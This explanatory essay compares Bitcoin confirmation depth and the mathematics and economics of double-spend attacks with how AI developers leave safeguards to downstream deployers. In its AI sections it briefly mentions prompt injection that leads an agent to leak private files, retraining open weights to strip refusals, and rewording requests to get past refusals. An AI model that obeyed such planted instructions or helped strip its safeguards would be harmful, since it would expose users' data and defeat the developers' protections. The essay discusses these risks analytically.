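# Bitcoin Confirmation Depth and AI Misuse: Should Safety Depend on Downstream Users?

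## How a Bitcoin payment becomes final and how an AI model reaches its users

Bitcoin is a digital currency that people send to one another over the internet without a bank. The network records payments in blocks, batches of transactions that join a shared chain about every ten minutes. A new payment is not immediately final, because a rival version of the chain can replace the latest blocks. A dishonest payer can exploit this to double-spend, which means paying someone and then getting the payment erased from the record so that the same coin can be spent again. To guard against this, the recipient usually waits until several more blocks have joined the chain. The number of blocks the recipient waits for is the confirmation depth. Companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models similarly leave some protective measures to the businesses that build products on those models.

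### From broadcast to block

Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous designer, explained in *Bitcoin* (2008) why digital cash needs a shared record. A coin is a chain of digital signatures, in which each owner signs the coin over to the next. The recipient can check the signatures but cannot tell from them whether an earlier owner also signed the coin over to someone else. A central mint could check that, but everyone would then depend on the company running it. Nakamoto instead proposed announcing all transactions publicly and having the participants agree on the order of transactions.

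To make a payment, the payer signs a transaction and sends it to the network's nodes, the computers that run the Bitcoin software, which pass it along. The transaction then waits in a pool until a miner includes it in a block. Miners use computing power to add blocks to the chain. A miner whose block stays in the chain earns newly created coins, plus the fees from the transactions in it.

To add a block, a miner must solve a puzzle by trial and error. The puzzle uses a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a seemingly random number. According to *Block Chain*, a chapter of the Bitcoin developer guide, the miner hashes the block's header, a short summary of its contents, and the block counts only if the result is no higher than a target. If the result is too high, the miner changes a spare field in the header and tries again. Finding a solution takes an enormous number of attempts,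 so a valid header is proof of work, which anyone can check with a single calculation. Every 2,016 blocks, the nodes reset the target so that the next 2,016 should take two weeks. This keeps the average time between blocks near ten minutes, however much computing power miners add.

Each header also contains the hash of the header before it. Anyone who alters an old payment changes the hash of its block and breaks the link to the next one. They would have to redo the work for that block and every block after it, while the rest of the network kept adding new ones.

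The puzzle has no shortcut, so a miner's chance of finding the next block equals its share of the network's total computing power. A miner with a tenth of the power finds about a tenth of the blocks. An attacker's share is usually written q.

Most miners join pools, which combine their computing power and split the rewards. The pool's operator gives members the block to work on. In a 2026 snapshot, Hashrate Index's *Top Bitcoin Mining Pools* credited Foundry USA with 268 blocks, or 26.59 percent, and AntPool with 21.03 percent. *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025*, by b10c, a pseudonymous developer who monitors the network, earlier estimated the same two pools' shares at 30 and 19 percent. Outsiders can't measure a pool's computing power directly, so b10c counts the blocks that carry its tag or payout address, and luck affects the figures somewhat. In both estimates, no pool has a majority,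 but the two largest together come close to one.

### Forks

Two miners sometimes find a block at almost the same moment. This creates a fork, in which the chain has two tips and nodes disagree because each keeps the block that reached it first. The next block usually settles the disagreement by adding work to one branch, which every node then adopts. People often call this the longest-chain rule, although Rosenfeld (2012), in *Analysis of hashrate-based double-spending*, points out that nodes compare the amount of work, not the number of blocks. Blocks on the losing branch become stale, and a payment that appeared only there drops out of the record.

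Most forks are one block deep. A deeper one occurred on 23 March 2026, and b10c (2026) collected the logs in *Two block reorg at height 941880*. AntPool's block number 941,881 reached the monitoring nodes at 15:49:53, and a block by the pool ViaBTC followed on top of it at 15:51:47. Foundry had found its own blocks at both heights, and just after 15:55 a third Foundry block appeared. Foundry's branch now had three blocks against two, so the network dropped the AntPool and ViaBTC blocks. *Two-Block Reorg Hits Bitcoin as Foundry Secures Longest Chain Advantage* (Live Bitcoin News) reported that their miners lost the rewards and that the payments in those blocks went back to waiting for confirmation. A shopkeeper who treated a payment as final after two blocks could have seen it reversed even though the customer had done nothing wrong.

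It is less clear whether Foundry did anything wrong. One poster in b10c's thread argued that Foundry had held back its first block until its rivals found their second. But another participant's monitor had logged an announcement of that first block three seconds after AntPool's, with 36 peers announcing Foundry's block and 9,914 announcing AntPool's. Foundry therefore seems more likely to have lost the race to spread its block than to have kept it secret. Its second block is harder to explain, because it appeared only when the third did. The developer Anthony Towns guessed from past records that forks this deep happen about once every three years.

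### A private double-spend

An attacker can produce such a fork on purpose. Rosenfeld breaks the attack into four steps. Suppose the chain has reached block 500, and a jeweller hands over a watch once a payment has two confirmations, counting the block that contains the payment as the first. (Nakamoto counts only the blocks after it, so figures from the two papers differ by one.)

1. The attacker broadcasts a payment to the jeweller.
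2. In secret, the attacker starts mining a different block 501. It contains a conflicting transaction that sends the same coins to an address the attacker controls.
3. Honest miners put the jeweller's payment into the public block 501 and then add block 502. The jeweller sees two confirmations and hands over the watch. The attacker has found only one secret block so far, and keeps going.
4. The attacker finds secret blocks 502 and 503 before anyone finds a public 503, and publishes all three at once. The secret branch contains more work, so the nodes switch to it.

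The jeweller now has neither the watch nor the money. After an accidental fork, the payment could go into a later block, but after this attack the nodes would reject it because the winning branch has already spent the same coins elsewhere. Publishing that branch before the jeweller handed over the watch would not have helped the attacker, since the jeweller would have seen the payment vanish and kept the watch.

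Nakamoto's rules limit the damage because every node checks every block. An attacker cannot create coins from nothing or take other people's coins, and can only rewrite payments the attacker made. The attacker can still cheat several sellers by paying them all in the same stretch of blocks, and honest miners lose their rewards for the blocks that the network drops. If the attack fails, the attacker has bought the watch at full price and used computing power on blocks that earn nothing.

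Each party controls a different part of the payment. The payer decides whom to pay. Miners choose which payments to include and which block to build on, but cannot alter a signed payment. Nodes reject blocks that break the rules. The jeweller decides when to hand over the watch, and no network rule sets that moment. Waiting longer lowers the odds of a successful attack if the attacker holds less than half the computing power. According to the Bitcoin Wiki's *Confirmation* page, the classic Bitcoin program labels a payment unconfirmed until it is six blocks deep, which takes about an hour, but six is only a convention. Merchants and exchanges can set their own number, and some sellers of cheap goods do not wait at all.

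### From developer to user

A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a very large collection of numbers that training adjusts step by step. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages of building one. The developer is the organisation that trains the model and releases it or sells access to it. It first gathers and cleans a huge body of text, images or other data. Pre-training on these data gives the model its general abilities. Post-training then refines its behaviour, partly by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Someone then combines the model with other software, such as a chat window or web access, to make a usable system. For example, ChatGPT is a system built around models such as GPT-5.

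A safeguard is any measure that makes it harder to use an AI system for harm, and safeguards can be added at nearly every stage. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data or train the model to refuse certain requests. Whoever assembles the system can add filters that block harmful inputs and outputs, check who the customers are, or watch for suspicious use.

The deployer is the organisation or person that builds the model into a product or runs it for others, and the user is the person who types the request. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT, and the legal definitions of these roles vary between statutes. The roles are easiest to distinguish when one firm builds on another's model, such as when an online shop wants a chatbot to answer its customers.

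Suppose first that the shop uses a hosted model, one that stays on machines the developer or its partner controls. The shop's software sends each customer's question over the internet and receives a reply. The shop writes the instructions that go with every question, decides who may use the chatbot, and can add its own filters for questions and replies. Some developers also let deployers train a model further on their own data. *AI Governance Roundtable #1* (Norhashim), a record of a discussion among industry, government and academia, gives this growing ability to adapt models as one reason for dividing responsibility more evenly between developers and deployers. Customers control only what they type, though clever wording sometimes gets around a refusal. The developer can retrain the model, tighten its filters for every deployer at once, or cut the shop off. But the shop knows what its chatbot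 is for and often who is asking, while the developer may see little more than the text of the request.

Now suppose the shop picks an open-weight model, whose trained weights anyone can download. The shop runs a copy on its own machines without the developer's involvement, and has to install any filters or monitoring it wants. Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model, including to remove its refusals. A person who does this for their own use is both deployer and user. Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot recall open weights after release and that the safeguards on these models are easier to remove. A developer may publish a safer version later, but the old copies still work.

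Almost everything the developer can do about an open-weight model therefore comes before release. Filtering the training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove afterwards, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors. Open release also has benefits, since researchers can study the model and smaller organisations can adapt it. Casper and colleagues put open-weight models only 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability.

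Real supply chains can be longer than this. Casper and colleagues find that responsibility for AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, is spread across cloud platforms and open-source projects as well as developers and deployers.

### Misuse and error

The people harmed may be outside the chain. When a criminal uses a model to break into a company's network, the company may never have dealt with the developer or the deployer. The same is true of someone whose photograph a stranger turns into a fake nude. Casper and colleagues report steep growth in both kinds of incident.

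These are cases of misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system by a person to cause harm. If the shop's chatbot invents a refund policy, that is an error, because nobody meant any harm and the system failed to work as intended. Bengio and colleagues call misuse "malicious use" and error "malfunction". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) divides the risks more finely into misuse, mistakes, misalignment (where a system acts against human intentions) and structural risks. Intent also decides the less obvious cases. If an outsider hides instructions in a web page so that somebody's AI agent reads them and leaks private files, the outsider is misusing the agent, even though its owner is innocent.

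Misuse is the right counterpart to a double-spend because in both cases someone deliberately tries to get past a protection and can look for its weakest point. A shop that tests its chatbot's answers for accuracy does little to stop a customer who wants help with fraud. Similarly, a jeweller who waits for enough blocks to guard against accidental forks may still wait for too few to stop a determined thief.

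The objection to relying on the jeweller comes from Georghiades, Mishra and colleagues (2023), in *Majority is Not Required*. They call the recipient's wait an unsatisfactory defence because "the security of the system is contingent on the actions of its users", and they want miners to carry the burden instead. Their paper is about cryptocurrency and does not mention AI. Applying the objection to AI developers who leave safeguards to deployers is an argument by analogy, which needs testing because the two systems may differ in ways that matter. In both, a designer leaves part of the protection to someone downstream, and the question is when that is acceptable.

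## Confirmation depth as a protection the recipient sets

Waiting protects the jeweller because an attacker with less than half of the computing power finds blocks more slowly than everyone else combined, so the attacker tends to fall further behind as the chain grows. The probability that an attacker can reverse a payment at a given depth depends heavily on the attacker's share of the computing power.

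### The chance of catching up

If q is the attacker's share of the computing power, the honest miners' share is p = 1 − q. Each new block reduces the attacker's deficit by one with probability q and increases it by one with probability p, regardless of what happened before. Nakamoto compared this to the gambler's ruin problem, in which a gambler with unlimited credit starts in debt and keeps playing, hoping to break even.

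Suppose the attacker is one block behind, and let x be the chance of ever drawing level. With probability q the attacker finds the next block and is level at once. With probability p an honest miner finds it, and the attacker is now two behind. Recovering from there means making up one block and then another, which has a chance of x times x. So

x = q + px²

This equation has two solutions, x = 1 and x = q/p. When q is smaller than p, the right one is q/p, because the attacker drifts backwards on average and does not always recover. An attacker who is z blocks behind has to make up one block z times over, so the chance of ever drawing level is

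(q/p)^z

Grunspan and Pérez-Marco (2017) prove the formula along these lines in *Double Spend Races*. For an attacker with a tenth of the mining power, q/p is 1/9, and the chance of making up three blocks is 1/729, or about 0.14 percent. For an attacker with 40 percent, q/p is 2/3, and that chance is about 30 percent. An attacker with half the power or more will eventually catch up from any deficit.

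To complete the theft, the attacker needs one more block after catching up, because a tie leaves the public branch in place. The chance of overtaking from z blocks behind is therefore (q/p)^(z+1).

### From Nakamoto's estimate to an exact figure

The jeweller cannot see how far behind the attacker is, because the attacker mines in secret. Nakamoto therefore considered every number of blocks the attacker might have found during the wait, multiplied the chance of each by the chance of catching up from there, and added up the results.

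This requires knowing how likely each number is. Nakamoto assumed that the honest miners took exactly the average time to find their z blocks. In that time the attacker finds zq/p blocks on average, and the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of how many random events fall within a fixed period. With λ standing for zq/p, the chance of a successful double-spend is

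1 − Σ (e^(−λ) λ^k / k!) × (1 − (q/p)^(z−k)), summed over k from 0 to z

An attacker with 10 percent of the computing power has about a 20 percent chance of catching up with the honest chain at z = 1, falling to 0.09 percent at z = 5.

Rosenfeld dropped the assumption about time. Honest miners are sometimes slow, and a slow run gives the attacker longer to mine. Time disappears from the problem if one looks only at the order in which blocks appear, since each block is then like the toss of a weighted coin. The number of blocks m that the attacker finds before the honest miners find their nth follows a negative binomial distribution:

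P(m) = C(m + n − 1, m) × p^n × q^m

Here C(m + n − 1, m) is the number of orders in which those blocks could have appeared. The rest of the calculation is the same as Nakamoto's.

Nakamoto's z is meant to exclude the payment's own block, but the formula gives the attacker a 100 percent success rate at z = 0. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco (2019) argue in *On Profitability of Nakamoto Double Spend* that the formula is correct only if the attacker already holds one secret block when sending the payment. Like Rosenfeld, they assume the attacker has that block, and they count the payment's own block as the first of z confirmations. Nakamoto hoped to prevent such a head start by having the recipient create a new address just before the sale. This does not work, because the secret block pays the attacker, who can mine it without the recipient's address.

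Suppose the jeweller hands over the watch after two confirmations, and an attacker with 10 percent of the mining power has already mined one block in secret. While the honest miners find two blocks, the attacker may find no more blocks, one more, or several.

| Blocks the attacker finds during the wait | Chance of this | Position when the jeweller hands over the watch | Chance of overtaking | Product |
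|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% | one behind | 1/81 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 16.2% | level | 1/9 | 1.8% |
| 2 or more | the remaining 2.8% | ahead | certain | 2.8% |

The products add up to 5.6 percent, so about one attempt in eighteen succeeds. Nakamoto's method gives 5.1 percent for the same case. The head start matters more than the correction here, because without the head start the sum is just under 1 percent.

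The relative gap between the two methods widens with depth. For an attacker with 30 percent of the power, Nakamoto's formula gives a risk of 4.2 percent at ten confirmations, but the true risk is 6.5 percent. At fifty confirmations, the true risk is tiny but still about fifty times Nakamoto's estimate.

### How fast the risk falls

Nakamoto stated that the risk falls exponentially with depth, and later authors repeated this, but Grunspan and Pérez-Marco found no proof in the literature and supplied one. They first showed that Rosenfeld's sum equals a single known function:

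P(z) = I_s(z, 1/2), where s = 4pq

This is the regularised incomplete beta function, which can be pictured as an area. Draw the curve t^(z−1)/√(1−t) for t between 0 and 1. P(z) is the fraction of the area under the curve that lies to the left of s. As z grows, the area crowds towards t = 1, and less and less of it remains on the left. For large z the fraction comes ever closer to

s^z / √(π(1−s)z)

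Each further confirmation therefore multiplies the risk by roughly s. For an attacker with 10 percent of the power, s is 0.36, so each extra block removes nearly two thirds of the remaining risk. For an attacker with 40 percent, s is 0.96, so each extra block removes only about 4 percent.

The table gives the number of confirmations that keep the chance of success below 0.1 percent. The waiting times assume ten minutes per block.

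| Attacker's share (q) | Depth by Nakamoto's formula | Exact depth, from Grunspan and Pérez-Marco | Wait at the exact depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 6 | 1 hour |
| 15% | 8 | 9 | 1.5 hours |
| 20% | 11 | 13 | 2.2 hours |
| 25% | 15 | 20 | 3.3 hours |
| 30% | 24 | 32 | 5.3 hours |
| 35% | 41 | 58 | 9.7 hours |
| 40% | 89 | 133 | 22 hours |
| 45% | 340 | 539 | 3.7 days |

The depth grows without limit as q approaches one half, where s equals 1 and waiting achieves nothing. Because s can be rewritten as 1 − (1 − 2q)², the depth depends on how far the attacker is from half of the power, and halving that distance roughly quadruples the depth. As the attacker's share goes from 30 to 40 to 45 percent, the distance halves twice and the required depth rises from 32 to 133 to 539.

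### Where six comes from

Rosenfeld traces the six-block convention to two assumptions: that an attacker is unlikely to gather more than 10 percent of the computing power, and that a risk below 0.1 percent is negligible. Both numbers are arbitrary. With six confirmations, a double-spend has a 0.06 percent chance of success if the attacker has 10 percent of the power, 2.3 percent if the attacker has 20 percent, 15.6 percent at 30 percent, and 49.3 percent at 40 percent. Against an attacker with 2 percent, three confirmations are enough to reduce the chance to 0.016 percent. Rosenfeld therefore calls six confirmations "overkill for casual attackers" and powerless against much stronger ones.

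No confirmation depth brings the risk to zero, since even a weak attacker can have a long run of luck. People still read the six-confirmation convention as a guarantee. *A Survey on Security and Privacy Issues of Bitcoin* (2017) describes a payment with six confirmations as having "zero risks of double spend", although it also notes that the number six is not special.

The 10 percent assumption is out of date. *How Many Bitcoin Confirmations is Enough?*, a post on Jameson Lopp's blog, notes that pools have exceeded that share since 2011 and that five did so when the post appeared. Foundry then had 36 percent, and in Rosenfeld's table an attacker of that size has a 50 percent chance of reversing a payment with three confirmations. Foundry's share was nearer 27 percent in the 2026 snapshot. For an attacker with 26 percent, the table puts the risk after six confirmations at 8.2 percent. These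 odds assume that the pool attempts the attack. The post argues that a pool would lose much of its business by trying, but adds that an outsider could briefly hijack one.

### Blocks, minutes and network delay

The formulas for a given depth don't include Bitcoin's ten-minute block interval. Rosenfeld concludes that the number of confirmations matters, not the time they take. On these assumptions, a currency that produced a block every minute would give the same protection after six minutes that Bitcoin gives after an hour.

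A recipient who has watched the blocks arrive can use their timing to estimate the risk that an attacker will reverse the payment. If the confirmations came slowly, the attacker had more time than usual. Suppose the attacker has 10 percent of the mining power and the honest miners take about 133 minutes to mine six blocks, twice the expected 67. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco's (2017) formula then gives a risk of about 0.4 percent, seven times the ordinary figure. The recipient can respond by waiting for another block or two.

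The analysis so far assumes that every miner hears of a new block instantly. In reality a block takes some seconds to spread, and honest miners who have not yet received it waste their effort on the old tip. *Bitcoin's Latency–Security Analysis Made Simple* (Guo and Ren, 2022) calculates limits on how much this delay can help an attacker using any strategy, not just the private double-spend. It does so with a simplified model that counts every honest block found too soon after another block as the attacker's. A real attacker can do no better than the attacker in this model, whose chances are simple enough to calculate. With a delay of up to ten seconds and a block every ten minutes, an attacker with 10 percent of the mining power does no better than one with about 11.5 percent would in a network without delay.

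With these figures, the chance of reversing a payment after six confirmations lies between 0.11 and 0.35 percent. Even the lower end is almost double Rosenfeld's 0.06 percent. That gap comes from the attacker's head start, not from delay. Guo and Ren's attacker starts mining in secret long before the payment and keeps any lead gained by luck, while Rosenfeld's starts with exactly one block. The classic calculation therefore understates the risk from an attacker who can choose when to buy.

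Network delay also lowers the share of mining power at which an attacker can defeat any confirmation depth, from 50 percent to 49.8 percent. *Security, Latency, and Throughput of Proof-of-Work Nakamoto Consensus* (Cao and Guo, 2023) derives limits on the necessary depth for any attacker below that share. For a 0.1 percent risk of reversal, the necessary depth is between 6 and 8 blocks against an attacker with 10 percent of the power, between 122 and 156 against one with 40 percent, and between 26,720 and 44,024 against one with 49.2 percent. At the normal block rate, that last range takes six to ten months.

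For Bitcoin's ten-minute blocks, then, delay matters little at ordinary attacker shares. It matters more when blocks are frequent, because honest miners waste a larger part of their work. Guo and Ren find much looser limits for the thirteen-second blocks that Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, used at the time. Shortening the interval to reduce recipients' wait therefore sacrifices some security. *Double Spending Analysis of Nakamoto Consensus for Time-Varying Mining Rates* (2024) describes the wider problem as a trade-off between security and latency, since every added confirmation makes honest customers wait too.

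### Whether an attack pays

An attack that succeeds one time in eighteen may still be a bad investment. An attacker who mines in secret gives up the rewards of honest mining and recovers them only if the secret branch wins. The probability tables suit a recipient who wants to prevent theft and assumes the customer is a thief. Rosenfeld considers them too cautious for ordinary trade, where most customers are honest and thieves attack only when they expect a profit.

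Grunspan and Pérez-Marco (2019) point out that the attack Nakamoto described is flawed because the attacker never gives up. With some probability the attacker falls hopelessly behind and keeps mining for nothing, so the expected duration of the attack is infinite and the attacker ends up ruined. A sensible attacker quits after falling some number of blocks behind and starts again with a new purchase. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco calculate the average income per unit of time from this version of the attack and compare it with the income from honest mining. Because the running costs are the same, the attack is worthwhile only if its income is higher.

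For an attacker with a small share, the smallest double-spend that pays is approximately

b / (2 × C(2z − 1, z) × q^z)

where b is the reward for one block. With 1 percent of the computing power and one confirmation, that is 50 block rewards. At the 2019 reward of 12.5 bitcoins and a price of 8,600 dollars, it came to 5.4 million dollars. With two confirmations it was 1,667 rewards, or about 179 million dollars. Hence their conclusion that one or two confirmations are enough for average payments when the attacker is small, far fewer than Nakamoto's table implies.

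The finding is narrow because the thresholds depend on the attacker's share and the block reward. The threshold is inversely proportional to the share at one confirmation and to the square of the share at two. The reward has since dropped to 3.125 bitcoins, so the same thresholds measured in bitcoin are now a quarter of what they were. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco add that cleverer strategies exist, including some that combine double-spending with other ways of withholding blocks. The amount in the formula is everything the attacker double-spends at once, so a jeweller selling a 5,000-dollar watch is safe after one confirmation only if the attacker is not also double-spending against a thousand other sellers in the same blocks.

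Economists can also calculate the safe value, which is the most value a block can carry before an attack breaks even. Georghiades and colleagues use it to argue that an attacker with 25 percent of the mining power can expect to profit even when recipients wait for six blocks.

### What it costs to secure large payments

So far the attacker has had less than half of the computing power, and waiting has made the attack less likely to succeed. An attacker with a majority will eventually succeed however long the recipient waits, so only the expense can deter the attack. In *Trust at Scale*, Budish (2024) asks how large that expense has to be and who pays for it.

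The argument has three steps. First, anyone may start mining, so miners join until their combined costs for a block equal its reward. If a block pays 250,000 dollars, roughly the average in recent years, miners spend about that much on electricity and equipment to produce it. Second, an outsider who wants to rewrite the chain must run more computing power than all the honest miners together for as long as the attack lasts. The attack is unprofitable if this costs more than the attacker can steal. Third, the block reward determines how much honest miners spend, and their spending determines how much power the outsider has to match. The payment to miners for each block therefore has to be large compared with the value of an attack, and it has to stay that large even when no one is attacking.

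In Budish's main example, recipients wait for six blocks and the attacker spreads the fraudulent payments over another six. The cheapest attack uses about 1.4 times the honest miners' power, lasts about 14 blocks, and costs about as much as mining 20 blocks. To deter it, the reward for each block must therefore be at least 5 percent of the amount at risk. Deterring a theft of 1 billion dollars would take 50 million dollars per block, or 2.6 trillion dollars a year. By the same ratio, the actual reward of about 250,000 dollars per block deters thefts of up to 5 million dollars.

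Longer waits help against a majority attacker, but much less than against a weaker one. If the attacker's payments and the recipients' wait together take a week instead of two hours, the period is 84 times as long, and the yearly cost of deterring the billion-dollar theft falls about 55-fold, to 48 billion dollars. Each extra block multiplies the protection against an attacker with 10 percent of the power, but only adds one more block's expense for a majority attacker. Rosenfeld had noticed this years earlier and called it "very poor security".

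Actual attacks might cost more or less than Budish's main figures. They might cost less because the attacker also collects the rewards for the blocks on the winning branch. Under ideal conditions, which Budish considers unrealistic, these rewards would repay the whole cost of mining those blocks. Attacks might cost more because Bitcoin miners use machines that are good for little else. If a successful attack made the currency collapse, the attacker's machines would lose their value too, which could raise the cost of the attack a thousandfold or more. Budish thinks this may be why nobody has attacked Bitcoin in this way. But the deterrent then depends on the danger of a collapse, which someone betting on one might welcome.

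Budish analyzes what Bitcoin's security would cost if it carried payments on the scale of the ordinary financial system. This does not contradict Grunspan and Pérez-Marco's finding that one or two confirmations are enough for an average payment, because they consider a small attacker and a modest sum, while Budish considers a majority attacker and a very large sum. To tell which result applies, a recipient has to know something about both the attacker and the money at stake.

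### What the recipient needs to know

Recipients know the value of their own payment, and rules of thumb for confirmation depth rely on this. The post on Lopp's blog lists one confirmation for payments under $1,000, three for payments up to $10,000, six up to $1 million and ten above that.

Recipients cannot observe the attacker's share. The nearest substitute is the record of which pools found recent blocks, and the same post links to a calculator that takes the largest pool's share over the past week as q. But this record covers only public mining. An attacker can rent machines or bribe other miners for a few hours, as Georghiades and colleagues note, and an outsider with new equipment does not appear in the record until the attack is over. If an existing miner moves its machines to a secret branch, the public blocks slow down, but with 10 percent of the power missing, the average interval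 grows only from ten minutes to about eleven, which nobody could distinguish from chance over six blocks.

The recipient can see part of the value that other people have at stake in the same blocks. Bissias, Levine and colleagues (2016) explain in *An Analysis of Attacks on Blockchain Consensus* that this value matters because one secret branch can cancel payments to many recipients, some of whom may wait for only one block. Even if the jeweller waits for six, the attacker may be stealing from less patient sellers in each of those blocks. They therefore advise the recipient to add up all the money that changes hands in the blocks during the wait, and to release the goods only when an attack would cost more than that total. Every new block makes the attack harder but also adds money the attacker could be stealing, so in their model security grows much more slowly with depth than the probability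 tables suggest.

The amounts are public, so a recipient can compute an upper limit as the blocks arrive. The limit is very loose because many transfers only move money between one person's addresses. Budish cites an estimate that such transfers make up about 90 percent of Bitcoin's recorded volume. The jeweller also cannot see which of the remaining payments come from the customer at the counter, or how long the other sellers intend to wait.

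## The argument that security should not rest on recipients

Georghiades and colleagues think the jeweller should not have to guess at an attacker's power or at other sellers' patience. Their argument has four premises:

1. Waiting protects a payment only if the recipient waits for enough blocks.
2. Some recipients will wait for too few, through "incorrect calculations or negligence".
3. The security of a payment system should not depend on what its users do.
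4. Miners can protect the system instead, at little cost and in their own interest.

Earlier papers on double-spending suggested only steps the merchant could take, such as refusing large payments or waiting longer. Georghiades and colleagues would instead let merchants "remain agnostic to the inner workings of the blockchain".

### What makes a defence user-dependent

Confirmation depth is a user-dependent defence, which means it works only if people downstream of the designer choose to use it, and use enough of it.

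A safe default protects people until someone switches it off. Suppose the jeweller's payment terminal waited for six blocks by default before printing a receipt. The jeweller would be protected without ever looking at the setting, but could still change it. People downstream cannot change a fixed rule, such as the one that makes nodes reject payments with forged signatures.

This matters for the second premise because negligent recipients usually do nothing. They still get the full benefit of a safe default, but they get none from a defence that depends on users to act. The six-block label in the classic Bitcoin program is not a safe default, since it changes only what the screen shows.

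Some user-dependent defences require recipients to do more than wait. *Double-Spend Counterattacks* (Moroz, Aronoff and colleagues, 2020) considers a victim who responds by mining on the original branch until it overtakes the thief's. The paper shows that the threat of this response can be enough to prevent the attack if the victim can mine on the same terms as the attacker. But few jewellers could rent that much computing power at short notice.

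### Cutting the prize instead of raising the cost

A longer wait raises the cost of an attack and lowers its chance of success. Georghiades and colleagues want miners to cut the prize instead, by limiting the total value of the payments in each block so that an attack would lose money on average. (Removing a dangerous ability from an AI model is a similar move, since it leaves less to gain from getting past the model's refusals.)

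In their model, the attacker and the honest miners start level and race to k + 1 blocks. The attacker wins by getting there first, and gives up if the honest miners do. The attacker's expected profit is

P × ((k + 1)b + T + f) − cost

P is the chance of winning the race, b the reward for one block, T the value of the payments in the targeted block and f the fees on those payments. A successful attacker collects k + 1 block rewards and takes back the payments and their fees. The cost is the attacker's share of the network's mining expense times the expected length of the race in blocks. The model assumes the worst case, in which every payment in the block belongs to the attacker.

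Setting the profit to zero gives the safe value T*, at which the attacker breaks even. This is the paper's equation 12:

T* + f = cost / P − (k + 1)b

Bissias and colleagues had derived the same formula seven years earlier to help the merchant decide how long to wait. Georghiades and colleagues would instead have the miner use it to keep the value in the block below the break-even point from the start.

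To argue that miners would do this willingly, they compare two reward functions. A naive miner, who ignores the possibility of an attack, expects

(chance of finding the block) × (b + f(T)) − mining cost

where f(T) is the fee income, which in their model rises with the value of the payments. This miner always fills the block with as much value as possible. A miner who takes the attacker into account expects

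(1 − P × A) × (chance of finding the block) × (b + f(T)) − mining cost

where A is 1 if the attack would pay and 0 if it would not. This reward also rises with T at first. Once T passes T*, the attack becomes profitable, A jumps to 1 and the expected reward drops. In the paper's simulations the reward peaks at T*, so the miner stops there.

The simulations treat mining as a mean-field game, a model of large groups in which each player responds to the average behaviour of the others. They compare naive miners with miners who watch for an attacker. When the attacker has 10 or 20 percent of the computing power, both kinds of miner do equally well because attacking is never profitable. At 35 percent, the attacker strikes in every round against naive miners, whose profits shrink, and at 45 percent naive miners lose money. Miners who watch for the attacker stay profitable at every level, but they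 give up some fees, and they give up the same fees when no attacker exists.

### The Bitcoin example

Georghiades and colleagues used Bitcoin data from a week in April 2023. The block reward was 6.25 BTC, and each block averaged 0.16 BTC in fees and 774.84 BTC in payments. They assumed only that mining was profitable on average, so its cost was no more than the sum of the reward and the fees, 6.41 BTC per block.

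With k = 6, an attacker with 25 percent of the computing power wins the race 2.43 percent of the time. By the paper's formula, the race lasts 12.97 blocks on average, so the attack costs 0.25 × 6.41 × 12.97, or about 20.8 BTC. Dividing that cost by the chance of success gives 856 BTC. Subtracting seven block rewards and the fees leaves a safe value of about 810 BTC, a little more than the average block carried. At 26 percent, the safe value is about 680 BTC, less than the average block carried, so the attack is profitable. This reproduces the paper's finding that Bitcoin's traffic was secure only against attackers with up to about a quarter of the computing power.

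The paper plots the safe value for k = 6 as a curve. The figures below were calculated from its formula using the 2023 inputs.

| Attacker's share (q) | Chance of success, k = 6 | Safe value, k = 6 | Safe value, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.4% | 810 BTC | 240,000 BTC |
| 26% | 3.0% | 680 BTC | 140,000 BTC |
| 30% | 6.2% | 350 BTC | 22,000 BTC |
| 40% | 22.9% | 98 BTC | 950 BTC |

Against an attacker with 26 percent, waiting for twenty blocks instead of six multiplies the safe value about two hundredfold. One extra block would have been enough, since the safe value at k = 7 is about 1,090 BTC. The first premise, that everything depends on the recipient's choice, is therefore right, but recipients can also make payments much safer by waiting longer. Georghiades and colleagues accept this, and say that their result does not make Bitcoin immediately vulnerable to such an attacker, because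 recipients of large payments are "(hopefully)" waiting for many more than six blocks.

The reward has since halved to 3.125 BTC, and BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) puts fees in late November at 38.69 BTC over 2,016 blocks, or about 0.02 BTC per block. At these figures, the safe value against an attacker with a 25 percent share at k = 6 falls from 810 to about 400 BTC, or 24 million dollars at the price on 27 November. If blocks still carried 774.84 BTC, an attack would become profitable at a share of about 22 percent. Two pools were close to or above that level in the 2026 snapshot, although a large share does not indicate that a pool intends to attack.

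### How far to trust the threshold

The 25 percent figure is probably too high, for several reasons. One is that the cost formula counts thirteen blocks for every failed attempt, which is the longest the race can last. Against a weak attacker, the honest miners usually reach seven blocks well before then, and under the model's rules the attacker stops at that point. Counting only the blocks actually mined lowers the safe value at 25 percent from 810 to about 570 BTC, and the break-even share to between 23 and 24 percent.

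The attacker in the model also has fewer options than a real one. Georghiades and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker cannot abandon a hopeless attack early or continue one that is nearly level with the honest chain. It also cannot start with a secret block already mined, which is partly why its chance of success with 26 percent of the hash rate is 3.0 percent, compared with 8.2 percent in Rosenfeld's table. Sompolinsky and Zohar (2016), in *Bitcoin's Security Model Revisited*, consider it impossible to set a useful lower limit on the cost of an attack when the buyer chooses its timing.

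A double-spend may cost some attackers nothing. *When Should Selfish Miners Double-Spend?* (2025) analyses a miner who withholds blocks to waste rivals' work, a strategy called selfish mining, and double-spends whenever the secret branch grows long enough. For some combinations of the attacker's share of mining power and the recipient's confirmation depth, withholding blocks already earns more than honest mining, so the double-spend adds no cost. No cap above zero can make such an attack unprofitable.

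The model leaves out network delay. It also assumes that the attacker is an outsider who mines only during an attack, and that honest miners never change sides. Georghiades and colleagues leave opportunistic insiders to future work, though they call this case critical to long-term security.

### Short waits that are not mistakes

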